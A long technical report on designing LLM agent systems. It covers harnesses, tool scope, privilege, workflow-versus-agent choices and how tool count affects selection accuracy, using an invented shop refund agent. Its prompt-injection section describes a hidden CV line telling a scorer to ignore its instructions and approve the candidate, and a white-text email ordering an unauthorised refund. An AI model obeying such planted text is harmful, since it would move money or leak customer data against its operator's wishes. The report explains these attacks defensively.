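# Designing LLM agent systems for early deployment: how many tasks, how much access and how many components

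## What an LLM agent system consists of and how its design is judged

A large language model (LLM) is a program that takes in text and produces text that plausibly continues it. On its own, it can draft an email but cannot send one. An LLM agent system connects an LLM to other software so that some of the model's output triggers operations such as database queries, payments or messages to customers. Companies use these systems to write software, search documents and answer customers. Some systems consist of one model and a few functions it can call. Others contain many models, stored memory and a component that divides up the work.

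An *agent* is a language model that runs in a loop, choosing an action, receiving the result and choosing again until it stops. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) treats this loop as the most basic piece of agent infrastructure and says that ReAct, a method that alternates written reasoning with actions, formalised it. A *tool* is a function the model can call to read or change something outside itself.

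The *harness* is the ordinary software around the model, which builds the model's input, runs its tool calls and enforces limits. Writers still use the word in different ways. Some use "scaffold" for what a developer assembles before a run and "harness" for the software that carries out the run, while others call a whole product a harness. *What makes a harness a harness* (Macedo, 2026) proposes a test with four conditions: a loop, an interface to tools, active management of what the model sees, and at least one control that works whether or not the model obeys. A hard cap of twenty tool calls is such a control, unlike an instruction asking the model to stop after twenty.

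### An invented example: the refund agent

In an invented example, an online shop gets a steady flow of emails from customers asking for refunds. The shop sets up an agent to read the emails, look up the orders and issue refunds where its policy allows them. The agent has one model and five tools.

| Tool | What it can read | What it can change |
|---|---|---|
| `read_email` | Any message in the support inbox | Nothing |
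| `find_order` | Any order: goods, price, delivery status, customer's name and address | Nothing |
| `issue_refund` | The payment record of the order | Returns money to the original payment method, up to the amount paid |
| `send_reply` | Nothing | Sends an email in the shop's name |
| `hand_to_staff` | Nothing | Puts the case in a queue for a person |

OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* distinguishes data tools, which fetch information, from action tools, which alter something. By these definitions, the refund agent has two data tools and three action tools, of which only `issue_refund` moves money.

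### One pass through the loop

A customer writes that the lamp in order 5182 arrived broken. The harness starts a run by building the *context*, which is the text the model is given for each decision. At this point the context contains the shop's instructions, a description of each tool and a notice that message 77 has arrived. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the same process in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, where the context consists of tool definitions, instructions and a series of messages. Each message has a role that indicates how much weight its content should have. The roles, from highest to lowest priority, are system, developer, user and assistant.

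The harness sends the context to the model, and the model returns either a final message or a request for a tool call. Here it returns a request, a short piece of structured text with the name `read_email` and the argument 77. Nothing has happened in the shop's systems yet. Anthropic's *How tool use works* states that "the model never runs anything on its own." The model receives a description of each tool and, later, the tool's output, but never the code that produces the output.

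Next the harness runs the function, using a credential that the shop has issued for the mailbox, appends the output to the context, and queries the model again. The context now contains the customer's words alongside the shop's instructions. With the email in its context, the model can request `find_order` for order 5182, and another pass begins.

The loop ends when the model returns a message with no tool call, or when the harness stops the run, for instance after a maximum number of passes. Bolin uses "turn" for everything from a user's message to the final reply, and notes that one turn could contain hundreds of tool calls. Each tool call lengthens the context, and every model has a context window, a limit on how many tokens (words or pieces of words) it can handle in one model call. The harness that *Agents' Last Exam* (2026) describes therefore ends each cycle by checking whether the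 context has passed a threshold. When the context passes Codex's own threshold, Codex compacts the conversation by replacing the history with a shorter list of items that represents it.

Xu (2026), in *AI Agent Systems*, writes one pass as a set of equations. In slightly simplified notation:

- oₜ = Observe(Eₜ) and mₜ = Retrieve(Mₜ, oₜ)
- ãₜ ~ π(· | oₜ, mₜ)
- âₜ = Validate(ãₜ)
- Eₜ₊₁ = Execute(Eₜ, âₜ) and Mₜ₊₁ = Update(Mₜ, oₜ, âₜ, Eₜ₊₁)

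E is the environment (the mailbox and the order system), M is whatever the system has stored, and π is the model. The harness observes, retrieves, validates and executes, and the model supplies only the second line. The sign ~ in that line means "drawn from a probability distribution", so the same email and stored information can lead to different proposals on different runs. Any statement about how well an agent works must therefore be about probabilities.

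A *tool chain* is a sequence of tool calls in which later calls depend on the results of earlier ones. The refund agent's usual chain runs from `read_email` to `find_order` to `issue_refund` to `send_reply`. *LifeMem* (2026) shows a similar chain from *τ-bench* (2024), a benchmark that tests agents in simulated customer-service conversations. A customer gives a name and postcode and wants to return an electric kettle and a wall clock. The agent finds the customer's account, fetches the order and then requests the return. The return request requires item numbers, which the agent has to get from the order record because the customer never mentioned them. If the lookup had returned the wrong record, the request would have contained the wrong numbers.

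### Workflows, orchestrators, sub-agents and memory

In a *workflow*, the developer fixes the order of steps and the model works within those steps. The shop could build its refund service as a workflow in which code fetches each email, the model extracts the order number, code looks up the order, the model judges whether the complaint fits the policy, and code pays any refund due. Anthropic's *Building effective agents* distinguishes workflows from agents by whether code or the model determines the path. OpenAI's guide uses "workflow" more broadly, for any sequence of steps towards a user's goal, so in that guide an agent is something that carries out a workflow.

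An *orchestrator* divides a task among sub-agents and combines their results. It may be a model that decides how to divide each task, or ordinary code that follows a division the developer wrote. A *sub-agent* is an agent that receives part of the task and works in its own context, so it has only the information it gets from the orchestrator and its own tools. Developers usually decide how many sub-agents there are, but some systems create sub-agents themselves, according to *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), joint guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and cyber-security agencies of four other countries.

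A *memory layer* stores information outside the model and later puts selected parts back into the model's context. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) separates short-term memory (the context window), working memory (a scratchpad) and long-term memory (a database). The refund agent has no memory layer, and each email starts a fresh context. If the shop added one, the harness could insert a note into the context that the same customer has reported three broken lamps since spring.

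### Scope, privilege and complexity

*Scope* is the set of responsibilities and tools that a developer gives to one agent. For example, the retail policy in τ-bench allows the agent to cancel or modify pending orders, return or exchange delivered ones, change a user's default address, and give information about profiles, orders and products. The agent must transfer any request it cannot handle with those actions to a human agent. Shopify's *Manage access scopes* and Google's list of Gmail permissions use "scope" to mean a single permission, such as permission to read orders. This report covers such permissions under privilege.

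*Privilege* is what the agent's credentials allow it to read, change, delete or send, regardless of its instructions. It can be much broader than the agent's tools suggest. For example, a `read_email` tool needs only Google's permission to view messages and settings, but it would work just as well with the permission to read, compose, send and permanently delete all of an account's email. With the broader permission, the model would still have no tool for deleting messages, but only the tool's code would prevent the agent from deleting them. Some of this gap exists because vendors bundle permissions. According to Shopify's *refundCreate mutation*, the call that creates a refund requires a permission over orders, and Shopify's permission to write orders also allows reading them, including customer data. *Least privilege* is the rule that a program holds only the access its current task requires.

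*Complexity* is the number of components (models, sub-agents, memory stores and chained tools) whose interaction determines the outcome. The refund agent has one model, no sub-agents and no memory store, and it usually chains four tools. Like most first deployments, it is near the simple end of the range.

A designer can change any one of these without changing the other two. Suppose the shop builds an agent only to answer the question "where is my order?" and connects it with an administrator's credential because that one was already available. The scope is a single task and the complexity is minimal, but the credential would allow someone to delete the product catalogue. If ten agents under an orchestrator instead search last year's orders for patterns in the complaints, all with read-only credentials, the complexity is high but the system cannot change any records. Scope can also change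 on its own. If the shop tells the refund agent to answer questions about delivery dates as well, the agent gains a responsibility but needs no new tool, credential or component.

*Architectures for Building Agentic AI* (Nowaczyk, 2025) similarly treats control structure (one agent or several), memory strategy and "action surface" (read-only tools, simulators, or tools with real side effects) as facets that a designer can combine freely. The Australian Signals Directorate also lists an agent's privileges and its access to tools as separate attributes. In practice the variables tend to increase together, since a new responsibility often requires a new tool, and a new tool often requires a new permission. That makes it easy to mistake one for another when something goes wrong.

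### Reliability, debuggability and trust

*Reliability* is the probability that the system does the task correctly, repeatedly and under the conditions of use. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) divides it into four dimensions, borrowed from fields such as aviation and nuclear power. Consistency is whether repeated runs of the same task give the same result. Robustness is whether performance holds up when a tool times out, a database returns its fields in another order or a customer phrases the request differently. Predictability is whether the agent's stated confidence matches how often it is right. Safety, in the paper's narrow sense, is how bad the consequences are when the agent fails.

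Their measure of consistency shows why an average success rate is not enough. They run the agent several times on each task, take the success rate p, compute (2p − 1)², and average the result over all tasks. Two versions of the refund agent could each handle half of all cases correctly but have different scores. If one always gets broken goods right and late deliveries wrong, p is always 1 or 0 and the score is 1. If the other gets every kind of case right half the time, p is 0.5 and the score is 0. The shop can work around the first version's failures by sending late deliveries to its staff, but the second version is equally likely to fail on every kind of case.

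Rabanser and colleagues calculate a safety score by multiplying the probability that the agent breaks a rule by the average severity of the breaches, on a scale that runs up to 1, and subtracting the product from 1. An agent that causes harm of the highest severity in one task out of a hundred scores 0.99. Because such a high score may hide a disaster, they keep safety out of their overall reliability score and treat any deterioration in it separately. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) adds recoverability and governability for systems that act on the outside world or retain memory. Recoverability is roughly whether people can put things right after a failure, and governability is roughly whether they can keep the system under control.

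*Debuggability* is how easily a person can find which step caused a failure, and why. If the refund agent refunds the wrong order, the customer may have mistyped the number, `find_order` may have returned the wrong record, the model may have confused two orders in a long email, or the harness may have dropped a detail when it compacted the context. All four errors lead to the same mistaken payment, so a person needs a *trace* to tell them apart. A trace is the ordered record of a run's inputs, model outputs, tool calls, results and approvals. Running the case again may not help, because the model may well do something different.

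*Trust* is how far the evidence justifies an operator in letting the system act without a check. It applies to particular actions, so the shop might have good grounds to let the agent look up orders unattended but none yet to let it refund €500. Xu ranks actions by risk, from read-only queries to irreversible operations such as payments. Nowaczyk's definition of reliability includes part of this idea of trust, because it requires evidence that failure modes are "known, contained, and recoverable". Keeping trust and reliability separate makes it possible to describe an agent that is reliable but that nobody yet has good reason to leave unsupervised.

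### Prompt injection

Rabanser and colleagues measure reliability under ordinary variation and accidental faults, but not under deliberate attacks, which an operator must also consider when deciding how far to trust an agent. One kind of attack, *prompt injection*, follows directly from the way the loop works. Prompt injection is text in material the agent reads that the model follows as if it were an instruction from its operator. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter's system that scores CVs. A candidate hides a line in the CV that tells the system to ignore its previous instructions and approve the candidate for interview, and the model may do so. Security specialists call this form indirect because the attacker doesn't interact with the system, but writes something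 that it will later process.

Attacks through outside text can work because a language model receives its context as a single run of tokens and predicts what comes next. David C points out that nothing inside the model separates instructions from data. A conventional database can keep commands and data apart, so it never executes a customer's surname as a command. Developers can mark outside text as data, and model makers can train models to give priority to instructions. These measures make an attack less likely to succeed, but they don't create a firm boundary.

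An attacker can reach the refund agent through `read_email`, since anyone can write to the shop. Someone could send a complaint about a lamp that also tells the assistant, in white text on a white background, to refund order 5190. If the model then requests `issue_refund` for 5190, the harness receives a well-formed call with a real order number and runs it with a valid credential. According to David C, the worst case is whatever an attacker could do with direct access to the system's tools, which here would mean refunding any order, reading any customer's address and sending email in the shop's name.

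## Choosing between a fixed workflow and an agent that plans its own steps

The first decision is whether code or the model determines the next step during a run. Some designs fall between the two, and the shop in the refund example could build its service at any of four levels of autonomy.

### Four levels of autonomy

At the lowest level, the system makes a single model call. Code puts the customer's email and the order record into one prompt, the model returns a category such as "damaged on arrival" or a draft reply, and a member of staff does the rest. The model doesn't choose any of the steps. The shop can test this design by running a few hundred old emails through it and comparing the answers with what its staff decided. But the model has only the information in the prompt, so if the customer forgot the order number, the model can't look it up.

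A workflow links several such calls with code. The developer can test each step separately and has only a few places to look when a refund goes wrong. But a workflow contains only the branches the developer thought of. If a customer writes one email about two orders, one broken and one late, the email goes to a branch meant for one order.

The shop could instead write the same steps into an agent's instructions and let the model carry them out with its tools. The model can handle the email about two orders by going through the procedure twice. But it can also skip a step, because the procedure is only text in its context. Testing is also harder, because five tools allow 625 sequences of four calls and nearly ten million sequences of ten, before counting the arguments. The shop can't test them all, so it has to run sample cases many times and estimate a success rate.

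At the highest level of autonomy, the agent gets a goal ("resolve this complaint fairly") and a set of tools, and plans its own steps. Because it does its own planning, it may handle cases that nobody foresaw, but nobody can list in advance what it will do. It also costs more to run. *Learning to Construct Practical Agentic Systems* (2026) compares engineered workflows with a free-planning loop that has the same model and tools, and calls the loop's extra cost the "agentic tax".

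The usual advice is to start with the simplest design and add complexity only for a reason. *Building effective agents*, Anthropic's December 2024 guide, gives this advice and says that one well-made model call, with retrieved documents and a few examples in the prompt, is enough for many applications. It recommends workflows for well-defined tasks, and agents for open-ended problems where a developer can't predict the number of steps. Anthropic based this on work with dozens of teams but published no measurements, and models have improved a great deal since. The advice leaves room for agents in customer support, which the guide names as one of two especially promising uses for them, partly because support conversations need outside information and actions. Anthropic gave refunds as an example of an action that software can handle programmatically.

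### What teams have deployed

The best evidence on what teams build comes from *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2026). Between April and November 2025, they interviewed 20 teams whose agents served real users, 14 in full production and 6 in pilots. They also ran a public survey that received 306 valid responses, and kept the 86 that described systems in production or pilots.

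In 16 of the 20 cases studied through interviews, the developers set the sequence of tasks in advance. One of these systems helps clinicians get an insurer's approval for treatment. It always looks up the patient's coverage, reviews medical necessity and then identifies risks, and the agent can decide how to proceed only within each step. Only one team let its agent explore without constraints, and that team used a sandbox (an isolated environment) with rigorous automated checks.

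In the survey, 68% of the 60 respondents who answered a question about steps also reported that their system ran at most about ten before a person intervened, and 47% reported fewer than five. In the interviews, teams said they set such limits because the problem was complex, the model's plans were unpredictable or responses had to be quick. Seventeen of the 20 teams had built their own harness instead of using an outside framework. They wanted to connect it to their own infrastructure, found the basic loop easy to write, or worked under security policies that ruled out certain libraries. Frameworks were more popular in the survey, where 61% of respondents used one.

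These percentages are not reliable estimates of market share, because of how the teams were recruited. Pan and colleagues started with teams in their own professional network, then widened the sample by advertising the survey at a Berkeley summit, a meetup, an online course and on social media. Teams chose whether to take part, every survey question was optional, and most of the interviewed teams were in the Americas. The researchers present the results as qualitative evidence of how practitioners approach deployment, not as fixed estimates of how common each practice is. The results also predate newer models, since teams that named theirs mentioned Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Opus 4.1 and OpenAI's o3, which have all been superseded.

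Even with a perfect sample, the study could not show that fixed workflows make deployments succeed, because it covers only systems that reached a pilot. If four-fifths of abandoned projects also used fixed workflows, the design would have made no difference, but nobody counted those projects. A team may also choose a fixed workflow because its business already follows a set sequence of steps, and the easy task could then explain both the design and the good result. Most of the interviewed teams could not have settled this themselves, since 15 of the 20 evaluated their agents without a benchmark. The interviews do show that teams knowingly gave up some capability to keep control.

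Other surveys add little on this choice. *Making Sense of AI Agents Hype* (Su, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 138 conference talks given by practitioners from September 2024 to September 2025. It found that systems that automate a process from end to end often use tightly controlled workflows, while interactive assistants get more freedom. Anthropic's *The 2026 State of AI Agents Report* found that 20% of organisations build their own agents and another 47% mix bought and custom components. The 20% is far below Pan's 17 out of 20, though the two studies asked different people different questions. Anthropic's *How enterprises are building AI agents in 2026* reports that 57% of organisations use agents for multi-stage workflows. Neither report's figures show whether code or the model chose the stages.

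### An experiment in favour of the prompt

Many teams enforce a procedure with a controller, a program outside the model that tracks the current step and gives the model instructions for that step only. Dennis, Diamond and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Prompting Obsoletes Agent Orchestration for Procedural Tasks*, tested whether this helps. They drew three customer-service procedures as flowcharts: travel booking (14 nodes), Zoom technical support (14 nodes) and insurance claims (55 nodes). Claude Sonnet 4.5 handled 200 simulated conversations per procedure under each of two designs.

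In one design, the model had the entire flowchart in its system prompt and tracked its own position in it. In the other, a controller built with LangGraph, a widely used agent framework, tracked the position. The controller gave the model the instructions for the current node and made another model call to choose a branch wherever the flowchart split. Claude Sonnet was also the judge, scoring every conversation from 1 to 5 on several criteria. The researchers counted a conversation as a failure if it scored 3 or less for task success.

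| Procedure | Failures with the whole procedure in the prompt | Failures with the controller | Cost per conversation (prompt / controller) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travel booking | 11.5% | 24% | $0.10 / $0.08 |
| Zoom support | 0.5% | 9% | $0.08 / $0.05 |
| Insurance claims | 5% | 17% | $0.22 / $0.17 |

The prompt design needed fewer calls (10 per insurance conversation, against 17 with the controller), but it cost 30 to 40% more because every call included the full flowchart.

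A model may give higher scores to text in its own style, so the researchers had OpenAI's GPT-4.1 score all 1,200 conversations again. The prompt design scored significantly higher in 11 of 15 comparisons, and the controller in none. The prompt design's advantage in how natural the conversations sounded mostly disappeared, so that part of the original result probably reflected the first judge's stylistic bias.

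Dennis and colleagues blame the controller's failures mainly on branching. If a model call misclassifies an insurance claim at the start, the agent asks the wrong questions, reaches the wrong decision on coverage and leaves the claim unresolved. They also argue that a model working node by node loses track of the conversation, but one of their examples is weak. They say the agent loses the detail that a budget of €2,600 is per person, yet in the printed excerpt the simulated customer first calls it the total for four people and only later says otherwise.

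The experiment doesn't contradict the survey. In both designs, a person had written the steps beforehand, and an agent that follows a 14-node flowchart would probably count as a structured workflow in Pan's study. The design that did worse was only one way of enforcing the steps, in which a model still chose every branch but saw less of the procedure. The shop's workflow checks whether the parcel arrived within the last 30 days by comparing two dates, without a model call that could get it wrong. The simulated agents also had no tools, so they couldn't move money or change records. Dennis and colleagues accept that a controller may still be useful for agents that work with outside systems, and for weaker models.

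### When code keeps track of the procedure

Two other experiments gave the agents tools and moved more of the control into code. The older one, *Beyond IVR* (Balaji, Mishra and colleagues, 2026), covers 703 simulated conversations in online retail, loan applications and telecommunications. Its controller applies a written condition to the result of each tool call. If a risk assessment returns "acceptable", for instance, the code moves to the approval node, and the model gets that node's instructions and tools. The experiment compared this with an agent that had the whole procedure and all the tools in one prompt. A conversation scored zero if any tool call was missing, unnecessary or out of order. Otherwise, its score was the share of arguments that were correct.

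GPT-4o averaged 0.72 with the controller and 0.56 with the single prompt. Almost all of the difference came from conversations in which something went wrong:

| Situation | Single prompt | Code chooses the next step |
|---|---|---|
| Tools work, customer has all the information | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| A tool fails | 0.51 | 0.86 |
| The customer lacks some information | 0.31 | 0.53 |

After a failure, the agent with the single prompt often went on to steps that depended on the missing result, while the controller prevented this. Newer models than GPT-4o, which dates from 2024, may notice failed lookups more often. The score also rewards exactly what the controller enforces, and the researchers' employer, Observe.AI, runs this design in its clients' contact centres. Still, the pattern is plausible, and designers can check for it by including failed tools and customers with missing information in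 their tests. Without those cases, the tests would have shown no benefit for GPT-4o.

In *PolicyGuide*, Kang, Yu and Hwang (2026) used a newer model, GPT 5.4, on τ²-bench, the successor to the τ-bench customer-service tests. They turned each company policy into a graph. Code tracks each customer request's progress through the graph, and a separate model call checks which requirement is still unmet and advises the agent before it replies. They counted a task as passed only if the agent succeeded in all four attempts, so the score measures consistency as well as ability.

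With this help, the agent passed 70 of 114 telecom tasks, up from 22 for an agent that had only the written policy. On retail tasks, the number rose from 68 to 70 of 114, which is not a significant difference. The reason may be that 54% of the requirements in the telecom policy call for steps in a particular order, compared with under 4% in the retail policy. For example, the telecom agent must diagnose a fault before suggesting a repair, then confirm that the repair worked. Most retail requirements are conditions that code can check when the agent tries to change something.

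Kang and colleagues also tried putting the graph into the agent's own prompt, with nothing outside the model tracking its progress. This is close to the design that won in Dennis's experiment, but on a subset of 40 retail tasks, the agent passed only 14 with the graph in its prompt, compared with 23 with the plain written policy. On 40 telecom tasks it did slightly better with the graph, passing 13 compared with 10. The samples are small, and the models and tasks differ from Dennis's, so both results can be right. A designer who wants to put a flowchart in the prompt should at least test it against ordinary prose.

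The tracking system adds about $0.40 per conversation, more than an entire insurance conversation cost in Dennis's experiment. Its gains also depend on the model. The share of airline tasks passed rose from 46% to 62% with GPT 5.4, but only from 72% to 78% with Claude Sonnet 4.6. The system is also only advisory, so an agent can get a blocked call through by immediately repeating it.

Checking only outcomes can also hide skipped steps. When Kang and colleagues checked telecom runs against the required order of events, only 17.5% of the plain agent's runs reached the right result with every required step in place, compared with 56% with tracking. A shop that checks only whether the right customer got the right refund would not notice an agent that skips the identity check but usually refunds the right customer anyway.

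A fixed sequence of steps doesn't make every part of a run repeatable. Dhage (2026), in *Harness Engineering for Predictable Agentic Systems*, ran two small open models 100 times each on a four-step finance task and a four-step legal task. Forcing the order of steps and the choice of tool made identical runs more common in one of the four combinations of model and task, and less common in two. The tool calls were already nearly identical, but the wording of a plan that the model wrote before starting varied. Once the harness required the plan in a set format and recorded only the standardised version, three of the four combinations scored perfectly for consistency, partly because the record no longer contained the text that had varied. Before measuring consistency, a designer has to decide which parts of the output need to be consistent, such as the amount of a refund but not the wording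 of the apology.

### Dividing the work between code and the model

Deciding what does the work inside each step matters as much as deciding what picks the next step. In *How to Build Reliable AI Agents*, Sharma and Hegde describe how a team at Salesforce learned this from a failing agent. The team wanted to cut wasted computing capacity across thousands of services, where 86% of containers (packaged units of running software) used less than a fifth of the processor time they had requested. This was difficult because several files could set the same value and override each other, and even experienced engineers often had to investigate to find out which one took effect.

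The first version gave a model access to the files and a prompt that explained how to find and change the settings. Each unfamiliar case led to another exception, until the prompt resembled "software written in English", but the agent became no more reliable. Splitting the job among several agents didn't help either. The same input could still produce a different plan on the next run.

The team then separated interpretation from calculation. A model reads the files, works out which setting takes precedence and passes on its findings in a structured format. Ordinary code calculates the new values with integer linear programming, a standard method for finding the best whole-number solution under constraints. A model then edits the files and proposes the change. Validation scripts, builds and tests check the result. Sharma and Hegde's rule is that code should handle arithmetic, scheduling and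 constraints. More generally, logic that developers can write as an algorithm and test "probably shouldn't live inside the model".

They report no failure rates from before or after, and they changed several things at once, so their account can't show how much of the improvement came from this division. The argument for it doesn't depend on those figures, because code of this kind always gives the same answer to the same input, and a model may not.

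*Performance, Scalability and Maintenance* (2026) compared conventional scripted automation with an autonomous agent on classifying medical exams in the same web portal. Both navigated the portal equally well, but the script classified 98.9% of exams correctly and the agent 96.5%. When the researchers repeated the test with the same patients, the agent's accuracy changed by 3.5 percentage points.

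Other tasks favour the agent. *Automating Computational Reproducibility in Social Science* (2026) compares agents with a workflow of fixed prompts at getting published research code to run and reproduce its results. When both used the same model, Qwen3-Coder, the agents consistently succeeded more often. Repairing code suits an agent because each error message determines what to try next, so nobody can write down the order of repairs in advance. The agent can also run the code to find out whether a repair worked. A refund agent can't check its work this way, because a payment to the wrong customer goes through without an error.

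Many systems contain both kinds of work. *RecSys Factory* (2026) describes an industrial system for maintaining recommendation software and summarizes the compromise as "autonomy at decision points, not over pipelines". The system's agent diagnoses a problem and proposes a change, and an operator decides whether to make it.

### What this means for the refund agent

Suppose the shop refunds goods that arrive broken if the customer reports the damage within 30 days of delivery. Before building anything, it can check how many of its last 200 refund emails a fixed workflow could handle. If nearly all of them concern one order and give its number, a workflow is enough. If 60 of them leave out the number, mention two orders or describe the problem too vaguely, the workflow would send 30% of the emails to staff, which is a reason to build an agent that can search for orders.

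In that case, the evidence favours one agent with a short written procedure, and with code in charge of the payment. The policy looks more like τ²-bench's retail rules than its telecom rules, because it consists mostly of conditions that must hold when the money moves. A separate controller to track the agent's progress would add cost for little gain. The work divides as follows:

| Question | Who answers it |
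|---|---|
| Which order does the customer mean? | The model, using `find_order` |
| Does that order belong to the person who wrote? | Code |
| Does the email describe damage on arrival? | The model |
| Did the customer write within 30 days of delivery? | Code |
| Has the shop already refunded this item? | Code |
| How much should the shop pay back? | Code, from the payment record |
| What should the reply say? | The model, with the amount filled in by code |

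The shop can put all of the code's checks inside `issue_refund`. The model then supplies only an order number, an item and a reason, so it can't propose an amount. If a check fails, or if `find_order` returns an error, the harness stops the run and calls `hand_to_staff`. This covers the situation in which the single-prompt agents of Balaji and colleagues did so much worse, without relying on the model to detect a failed lookup. The developer can test every check with ordinary software tests, and needs sample emails only to evaluate how well the model identifies which order the customer means and whether the email describes damage.

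The same checks limit what a prompt injection can do. If an email about a broken lamp contains a hidden request to refund order 5190, the model may pass that number to `issue_refund`, but the function will reject it because the order belongs to someone else. An attacker who forges the other customer's email address could get past that check, but the money would go back to the card that paid for the order. The model can also be wrong about the damage, so a customer who lies convincingly about a broken lamp will get a refund, as they might from a member of staff.

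## Limiting how many responsibilities and tools one agent has

The refund agent has one responsibility and five tools. If it works well, the shop will want it to track parcels, arrange returns and help with sales. Most new responsibilities bring new tools. The model chooses from the whole list of tools at every pass through the loop, so new tools can cause mistakes even in work the agent used to do well. Most of the evidence is about tools, which are easier to count than responsibilities.

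### How extra tools cause errors

One cause is that tool definitions normally take up space in every model call, whether or not the model uses the tools. *How Many Tools Should an LLM Agent See?* (Repantis, Gawde and colleagues, 2026) puts a tool description at roughly 200 tokens, but definitions that list every parameter can be much longer. A companion paper, *The 99% Success Paradox* (Repantis, Singh and colleagues, 2026), cites an example in which 58 tools took up about 55,000 tokens, or nearly 950 each, before the agent had read a request.

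*Scalable LLM Agent Tool Access in the Cloud* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes the system that connects agents to tools at Alibaba Cloud. The definitions of 120 network-management tools there took up more than 166,000 tokens with two Qwen models, and one of them, Qwen3-MAX, needed over 100 seconds to choose a tool and fill in its arguments. With 60 of these tools, a task of about ten model calls cost $1.00 with Claude Opus 4.5 and $0.06 with Gemini 3 Flash, even though caching avoided reprocessing the definitions each time. Models also tend to become less reliable as the context grows, whatever fills it. As the number of tools rose, the share of requests for which the model called no tool increased from 8% to 19%.

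Similar tools cause a different kind of error. If the shop adds `issue_store_credit` next to `issue_refund`, an email that reads "I want my money back" fits both descriptions fairly well. A tool can also be relevant but premature. `issue_refund` looks like the obvious choice for an email about a refund, but the agent has to find the order first. For this reason, *ToolChoiceConfusion* (2026) argues that a tool's relevance to the request is a poor guide to whether the model should have it at a given step.

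General-purpose tools are a problem because they fit almost any request. An agent with a `search_everything` tool may use it to look for order 5182 and get back three help pages about lamps, when `find_order` would have returned the order.

### A catalogue that grew from 51 to 584 tools

The most detailed measurements come from *Scaling Enterprise Agent Routing* (Gillespie and Perry, 2026). Gillespie and Perry work at Superhuman, whose workplace assistant has 584 tools in 110 packs. Some packs contain a single tool, such as a translator, while the Gmail pack has more than 15. They call the packs agents, but in their experiment the packs are groups of tools from which one model chooses.

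They drew smaller catalogues from the full one, starting with 10 packs and 51 tools, and tested GPT-5.1, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 at each size. They used GPT-4o to write 4,105 test requests. Some named the tool ("send a Gmail"), and others only described the need ("email the team about Monday's deadline"). The models only had to select tools, not run them.

Several tools may suit one request, so the score has to allow for partly correct answers. *Precision* is the share of the selected tools that are valid, and *recall* is the share of the valid tools that the model selected. *F1* combines them:

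F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose three tools could send the email about the deadline, and the model selects one of them and a calendar tool. Its precision is 1/2, its recall is 1/3, and its F1 is 0.4. F1 is high only when precision and recall are both high.

When the request named the tool, F1 stayed above 90% at every catalogue size. When it didn't, F1 fell by 16 to 23 points between the smallest catalogue and the full one:

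| Model | Synthetic, 51 tools | Synthetic, 584 tools | Synthetic, 20 shortlisted from 584 | Production, 584 tools | Production, 20 shortlisted from 584 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 58.2% | 42.1% | 52.5% | 27.9% | 44.4% |
| GPT-5.1 | 63.7% | 40.6% | 51.9% | 36.2% | 46.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 66.3% | 45.9% | 55.9% | 32.2% | 45.5% |

The production columns come from 1,435 requests by real users of the assistant. Three linguists independently judged which tools were valid for each request. The scores are probably lower because real users make spelling mistakes and write fragments, and because none of these requests named a tool.

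The drop in F1 somewhat exaggerates the damage, because F1 penalises a model for leaving out valid tools even when one is enough. An average request had 3.2 valid tools in the full catalogue, up from 1.6 in the smallest. A model that selects only Gmail when two other tools would also have worked gets an F1 of 0.5, but the user's email still goes out. For GPT-5.4, recall fell from 55% to 37%, while precision fell only from 68% to 60%. In the full catalogue, GPT-5.4 selected no valid tool for 31% of the synthetic requests, which is a more practical measure of the damage.

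To find out where the errors came from, Gillespie and Perry built an artificial shortlist of 20 tools that always contained every valid tool, with random tools in the remaining places. With this perfect shortlist, GPT-5.4 scored 79.0% in the smallest catalogue and 68.8% in the full one. With a real shortlist, it scored 52.5% in the full catalogue. They call this 16-point difference the *retrieval gap*, which better searching could close. The *confusion gap* is the 10-point fall from the smallest catalogue to the full one with the perfect shortlist, where the model had the right tools in its context but didn't select them all.

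These two figures don't fully separate the causes. The random tools in the perfect shortlist are easier to rule out than the lookalikes that a real search returns, so some of the retrieval gap is due to confusion. Some of the confusion gap comes from the larger number of valid tools that the model had to list. With the real shortlist, GPT-5.4's precision was almost the same in the smallest catalogue (73.7%) as in the full one (72.5%), so most of the decline that remained after shortlisting came from the model leaving out valid tools rather than selecting wrong ones.

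The real shortlist relied on an embedding model, which turns texts with similar meanings into similar lists of numbers. Code compared the request with every tool description and passed the 20 closest tools to the language model. This step added about 50 milliseconds. The shortlist recovered 10 to 11 points on synthetic requests and about 10 to 17 on production ones. Much of the benefit came from sending fewer specific requests to general-purpose tools. In the full catalogue, this happened in 19% of GPT-5.4's selections without a shortlist and 4% with one.

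The recovery looks less certain on the 731 requests whose intended tools were in the catalogue at every size. Gillespie and Perry found that F1 on these requests fell by 14.9 points as the catalogue grew, which confirms that the growth caused the decline, but the shortlist recovered only 3.1 points. They don't explain why this is less than a third of the gain on the whole set. General-purpose tools, which were in every catalogue, may have been the right answer unusually often in this group, so keeping them off the list did less good.

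Gillespie and Perry recommend shortlisting for catalogues with more than about 30 packs, or 180 tools. This threshold is specific to their catalogue, which contains several email clients, writing aids and project trackers. An agent might manage with more tools if their functions are clearly different, or have trouble with far fewer if, for example, five of them edit documents.

### Whether the number of tools or their similarity matters more

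The Alibaba Cloud study also measured a decline in accuracy, but a gentler one. On the public benchmark ToolBench, Qwen3.6-plus chose the right tool 92.4% of the time when it had 15 tools to choose from and 78.2% of the time when it had 640.

A different researcher, Li (2026), in *When Single-Agent with Skills Replace Multi-Agent Systems and When They Fail*, found a much steeper fall. Li tested skills, which are written instructions for particular kinds of task that a model selects by their descriptions. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini selected the right skill more than 90% of the time from up to 20 skills, but only about 20% of the time from 200. Li fitted this formula to the results:

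accuracy ≈ α / (1 + (S/κ)^γ)

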